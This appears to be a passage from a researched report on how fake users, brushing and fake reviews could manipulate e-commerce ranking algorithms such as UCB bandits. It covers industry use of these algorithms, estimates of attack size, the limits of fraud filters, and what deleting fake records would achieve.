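The closest match is a live test on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace. *Contextual User Browsing Bandits for Large-Scale Online Mobile Recommendation* (2020) reports that algorithms in the test chose 12 products out of about 40,000 to show on users' phones. According to Yan's *Bandits for Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of bandit algorithms in industry, Alibaba's algorithm was a version of LinUCB, a type of UCB that predicts a product's click rate from its features and adds a bonus for the uncertainty of that prediction. The Taobao researchers left PBM-UCB out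 of the test because their platform couldn't feasibly store a mean and a variance for each of the 40,000 products.

In ordinary UCB, 256 fake non-clicks count against one product, but in LinUCB they also lower the predictions for products with similar features, and real clicks on those products partly offset the effect. The number of fake users in Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to Taobao's algorithm.

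Other reports of UCB in e-commerce concern content and advertising. *Adaptively Optimize Content Recommendation Using Multi Armed Bandit Algorithms in E-commerce* (Xiang, West and colleagues, 2021) uses UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. *Adversarial Gradient Driven Exploration for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2021) describes a month-long live test on a large e-commerce advertising system, with a UCB variant as one of the baselines. The system explored only items with fewer than 3,000 impressions.

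A limit like that could let attackers suppress a product with fewer fake impressions. At a click probability of 2%, ordinary UCB keeps giving a product new chances until it has about 34,500 examinations without a click. With the limit, the bonus disappears after 3,000 impressions, including fake ones. The product's position then depends on the store's ordinary prediction model, which may or may not give much weight to the bad record.

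Thompson sampling has been used at a larger scale. Alibaba used it to choose display ads for tens of billions of queries a day during its main shopping festival in 2020, according to *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020). DoorDash, a food-delivery company, uses Thompson sampling to run experiments and calls it "the industry's most popular choice". The company typically updates its algorithm once a day.

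Slow updates would change the attack on UCB because, as Yan points out, the algorithm keeps making the same choice until new feedback arrives. In Theorem 1, the fake users have to drag down both products to keep product one on display. A store that updated once a day would leave product one there all day, however badly it did. If no real customers came that day, 256 fake visits would be enough, a quarter of the number in the theorem. But in a busy store, real customers would also be clicking on product one all day.

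*Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Soboleva, Pudovikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a UCB algorithm for ads on the marketplace Avito. It ranks ads by an index, which is an upper bound on the ad's click rate multiplied by the price the advertiser pays per click. If fake users halved an ad's index, the advertiser could win the position back by doubling the price. Soboleva and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic and real data. Part of their motivation is that a platform can badly underestimate the click rates of older items because of their early performance, a weakness that Theorem 1 also depends on.

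Clicks are also only one input to a typical product ranking. *Behavioral Feature Boosting via Substitute Relationships for E-commerce Search*, by Dong, Momma and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes a ranking model that also uses purchases, ratings and additions to the shopping cart. For a new product, the model borrows these signals from similar products. It has been in use with customers since 2025. This borrowing should make an early attack harder, because fake users can no longer supply all of a new product's data. But if sellers have faked signals for the similar products, those are borrowed too.

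Many stores explore without UCB. The platform in *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) fills the top positions by predicted relevance. Further down, it gives each slot to a new item with a fixed probability, and picks more relevant new items more often. An older product that fake users had suppressed would get none of the slots given to new items. An algorithm that reorders recommendations and deliberately explores now handles the main traffic on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD. *DEGR* (2026) reports that it raised a measure of click-through by 1.22% in a seven-day test.

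Advertisers buy some of the positions in search results. Columbia Business School reports that sponsored listings made up between 16% and 26% of results in an eight-day experiment on the Indian marketplace Flipkart. *The Impact of “Retail Media” on Online Marketplaces*, the journal article on the experiment, examines the effects of giving these listings the most visible positions. A paid listing can displace a good product there, regardless of the product's record of clicks. Other stores have ranked products by sales. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* describes a test at a large retailer in which personalized rankings led to more purchases than a ranking based on bestsellers.

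In a press release about the work of Golrezaei and colleagues, MIT Sloan (2020) described UCB-based methods as among the "commonly used" algorithms for ranking products. Published evidence shows that companies use UCB and related algorithms for recommendations and advertising, but the evidence that large stores use them for their main search results is much weaker.

### Fake orders, clicks and reviews

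Sellers fake orders to climb the rankings. *To Brush or Not to Brush* (Jin, Yang and Hosanagar, 2022) describes this practice, known as brushing. The seller gives a professional brusher the money for an order and ships an empty parcel or a worthless item, and the brusher then writes a good review. An Alibaba vice president estimated that 1.2 million Taobao merchants, about 17% of the total, faked 500 million transactions worth 10 billion yuan in 2013. That averages roughly 400 fake orders per merchant, at about 20 yuan each. One merchant said that several dozen fake orders a day for a week could bring a product onto the first five pages of search results.

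A fake order often involves fake clicks. According to Jin and colleagues, sophisticated brushers imitate a real shopper's browsing and clicking before they order. If the store records visits as a cascade, the brushers also slightly suppress the products listed above the seller's.

There is less evidence on fake clicks alone. In *How to make online product rankings more trustworthy*, Golrezaei writes that click farms hire out fake users, and mentions reports that some Amazon sellers pay "black hat" companies $10,000 a month for top positions. The journal version of Golrezaei and colleagues' paper cites a July 2018 *Wall Street Journal* article, "How sellers trick Amazon to boost sales". The $10,000 is the price of a whole service, so we can't tell from it how many fake clicks the sellers bought, if any.

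*Statistical Detection of Collective Data Fraud* (2020) uses "click farming" to mean creating fake transactions and giving products high ratings. A figure for click farming in that sense does not measure the number of fake clicks.

Better figures exist for clicks on advertisements. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) cites measurements suggesting that a third of the clicks supplied by ad networks could be fake. But people fake ad clicks for other reasons, usually to earn money from each click or to use up a competitor's advertising budget, so the share of fake clicks on ordinary product listings could be far lower.

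Fake reviews have drawn the most attention from regulators. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes brokers who recruit reviewers through Facebook and similar sites and pay them with free products or commissions. A fake review can raise a product's position if the store's ranking uses ratings, but it also influences shoppers directly, even when the ranking doesn't change. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) distinguishes Amazon shoppers who believe fake reviews and buy worse products from those who stop trusting ratings and miss good ones.

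In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has opened several investigations into large platforms. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site. Osborne reports that this investigation was still open as of October 2026, with no finding. These actions all concern reviews, and a ban on fake reviews doesn't stop a visitor from looking at a product and deliberately not clicking.

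There is even less evidence of attacks on rivals, though suppression is the main part of Theorem 1. In *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing*, Rijo (2026) reports one seller's claim that a competitor used a small number of buyer accounts to place orders, demand refunds and leave one-star feedback. According to the seller, the same accounts then complained that the goods were counterfeit, and Amazon suspended the seller's entire account. An Amazon moderator took the concerns seriously but had "almost zero ability" to look into what buyers were doing.

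Nobody has confirmed the seller's story. If it is true, the competitor used a few accounts to get all of the seller's products taken off the site in under three weeks. That would have been easier than misleading a ranking algorithm, because pushing down a single product by withholding clicks can take tens of thousands of visits at realistic click rates.

### Why a rise in rank doesn't identify the algorithm

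The Taobao merchant's fake orders could have worked under many kinds of ranking. A bestseller list would have counted them as sales, a prediction model would have treated them as a sign of popularity, and a UCB algorithm that learned from purchases would have raised the product's empirical reward. In each case, the seller would have seen the product move up the results.

The timing of a product's rise doesn't show that brushing caused it either. Sellers may brush when they launch a product, cut its price or start advertising it, and each of these can bring in real customers. Once the product has moved up, its higher position brings in more. Outsiders can't show that fake users misled a UCB algorithm, because they don't have the store's records of which products it showed, what feedback it recorded and what each product's index was at the time.

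There appears to be no published case of fake users misleading a deployed UCB product ranker. Golrezaei and MIT Sloan both describe the algorithms as vulnerable, but neither names a store where this has happened. The lack of published cases isn't strong evidence that none have occurred, because a store that discovered one would have little reason to publish it.

### How quickly attention falls

Position bias is easier to measure, because a store can shuffle its results. The travel site Expedia released a data set of searches made between November 2012 and June 2013, about 30% of which showed hotels in random order. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used the randomly ordered searches to separate the effect of a position from the quality of the hotels that usually occupy it. A higher position brought a hotel more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference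 to whether they booked it. On average, moving a hotel down one place had the same effect as making it $1.92 more expensive to consider. Earlier estimates made without random rankings were higher.

Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, analysed 51,510 of the random searches. Each step down the list lowered a hotel's chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points. Over 25 positions, the decline adds up to about 4.7 percentage points, which is more than the average hotel's click rate of about 4.3%.

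The effect was also larger for more attractive hotels. For a hotel whose features were at the 10th percentile of attractiveness, each step down the ranking lowered the click rate by about 0.08 percentage points. For one at the 90th percentile, the drop was more than three times as large. The click models predict this, since a product that few people want has few clicks to lose, so fake users do the most harm when they demote a good product.

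These click rates give a rough idea of how large an attack would be. With a click probability of 4.3%, the two-product count from earlier comes to about 15,000 fake visits for a million visitors, or 1.5%. The figure could be off in either direction. The data set includes only searches with at least one click, which makes the click rate look too high. But it also counts hotels that nobody scrolled down to, which makes the rate look too low.

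Expedia's data is old, and people choose hotels differently from household products. A newer study of product search, *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026), finds that click incidence falls from 16.5% at the first position to 4.0% at the tenth. The ranking was not randomized, so part of this decline may come from better products being placed higher. The data set's documentation also doesn't specify whether products are listed in the order shoppers saw them, though the steady decline suggests they are.

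Even taken at face value, this decline is much gentler than in the earlier example, where only 6.4% of shoppers reached the fourth slot. Here the tenth position gets about 24% as many clicks as the first. A suppressed product that needed 1,500 real examinations to recover would get them from about 6,200 visitors in the tenth position, compared with 23,400 in the example's fourth slot. So a product that stays on the first page may recover faster than the example suggests. These figures don't cover later pages, where sellers who hire brushers say nobody finds their products.

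### What fraud filters catch

Stores filter bots out of their traffic. For example, *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes a two-week live test of a search ranking in which the researchers removed bot traffic from the results. It is hard to find out how well such filters work on product listings, but researchers have published detection rates for ad clicks.

Nagaraja and Shah tested two methods of detecting fake clicks. The first looks for clicks that copy the patterns of real ones. It caught about 81% of fake clicks in attacks designed to be hard to notice, and wrongly flagged 110 of every 100,000 clicks. In the second, the ad network plants a pattern of "bait" clicks on a user's device, so that software copying the user's clicks copies the bait too. This method caught 95%, with at most 30 false alarms per million clicks.

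Fraudsters, however, adapt to avoid detection. *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (2021) found mobile apps that wait for the user to click on an ad, then add a fake click after a random delay. The timing varies between users and closely resembles human behaviour. Brushers make their fake orders look genuine by shipping real parcels. Jin and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found platforms caught and seriously penalized only a small proportion of the sellers involved in brushing.

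An imperfect filter can still make an attack impractical. If it removes 81% of fake visits as they arrive, the attacker needs about 5.3 times as many. The attack in Theorem 1 then takes about 5,400 visits instead of 1,024, which is still a tiny share of 8.9 million. But at a click probability of 2%, the attack takes about 370,000 visits instead of 70,000 at a store that expects a million visitors, so the attacker would probably give up.

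This calculation assumes that the filter catches visits without a click as easily as visits with one. Nagaraja and Shah's methods are designed to detect fake clicks, and only about 700 of those 70,000 visits contain a click. In the rest, the visitor looks at a product and leaves, as most real customers do. To recognize these visits as fake, a store would need other signals, such as many visits from the same device or a sudden drop in one product's click rate.

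*Statistical Detection of Collective Data Fraud* suggests looking at sellers instead of users, because trained workers can easily get past a system that checks each user's behaviour. Even if each fake transaction looks realistic, a large number of them distorts the pattern of the seller's transactions. The same idea could work for withheld clicks if the store compared each product's recent record with its earlier record. That wouldn't protect new products, which have no earlier record.

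Stricter enforcement may not help shoppers either. Jin and colleagues model two competing sellers, one with a more popular product. If brushing becomes more expensive, the seller of the popular product may brush less. The other seller then has a better chance at the top position and may brush more. In their model, shoppers can be worse off than if the store had ignored sales altogether.

### Removing fake records afterwards

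A store may identify fake visits only after they have affected the ranking. The effect of deleting them depends on which ones it finds. Suppose 10,000 real customers have seen product two in the store from Theorem 1. The fake users examined product one 256 times and product two 768 times, and clicked 512 times, always on product two.

| Records the store deletes | Product one's index | Product two's index | Product the next customer sees |
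|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.55 | two |
| All visits with a fake click | 0.25 | 0.53 | two |
| Half of all fake visits | 0.35 | 0.55 | two |
| 81% of all fake visits | 0.57 | 0.54 | one |
| All fake visits | none, as it has no record | 0.54 | one |

Deleting every fake click doesn't return product one to the top, because the 256 visits without a click still keep its ranking down. The store has to find and remove nearly four fifths of those visits. The next customer then sees product one and clicks, and it stays on top. The store still can't recover the roughly 5,000 clicks it has already lost.

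With other algorithms, the store would have more to do after cleaning its records. It would have to rebuild the graph from the remaining data if it uses FAR, or retrain the model if it uses a prediction model.

Rankings based on sales are harder to repair, because the fake orders lead to real ones. Suppose two equally good products have equal total sales, and each would sell ten units a day in the upper position and four in the lower one. One seller fakes 50 orders and takes the upper position. After 30 days, that product has 300 new real sales and its rival has 120. If the store deletes the 50 fake orders, the product is still 180 sales ahead. Counting only the past week's sales doesn't help, since the product leads by 70 to 28 in that week too.

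Osborne recommends penalizing offenders, including by ranking their products lower in search results. In this example, that would put the honest seller back on top, and the sales gap would begin to close. Without such a penalty, the offender's advantage can last. Jin and colleagues extended their model to an unlimited number of periods and found that even one round of brushing can have a lasting effect on shoppers.
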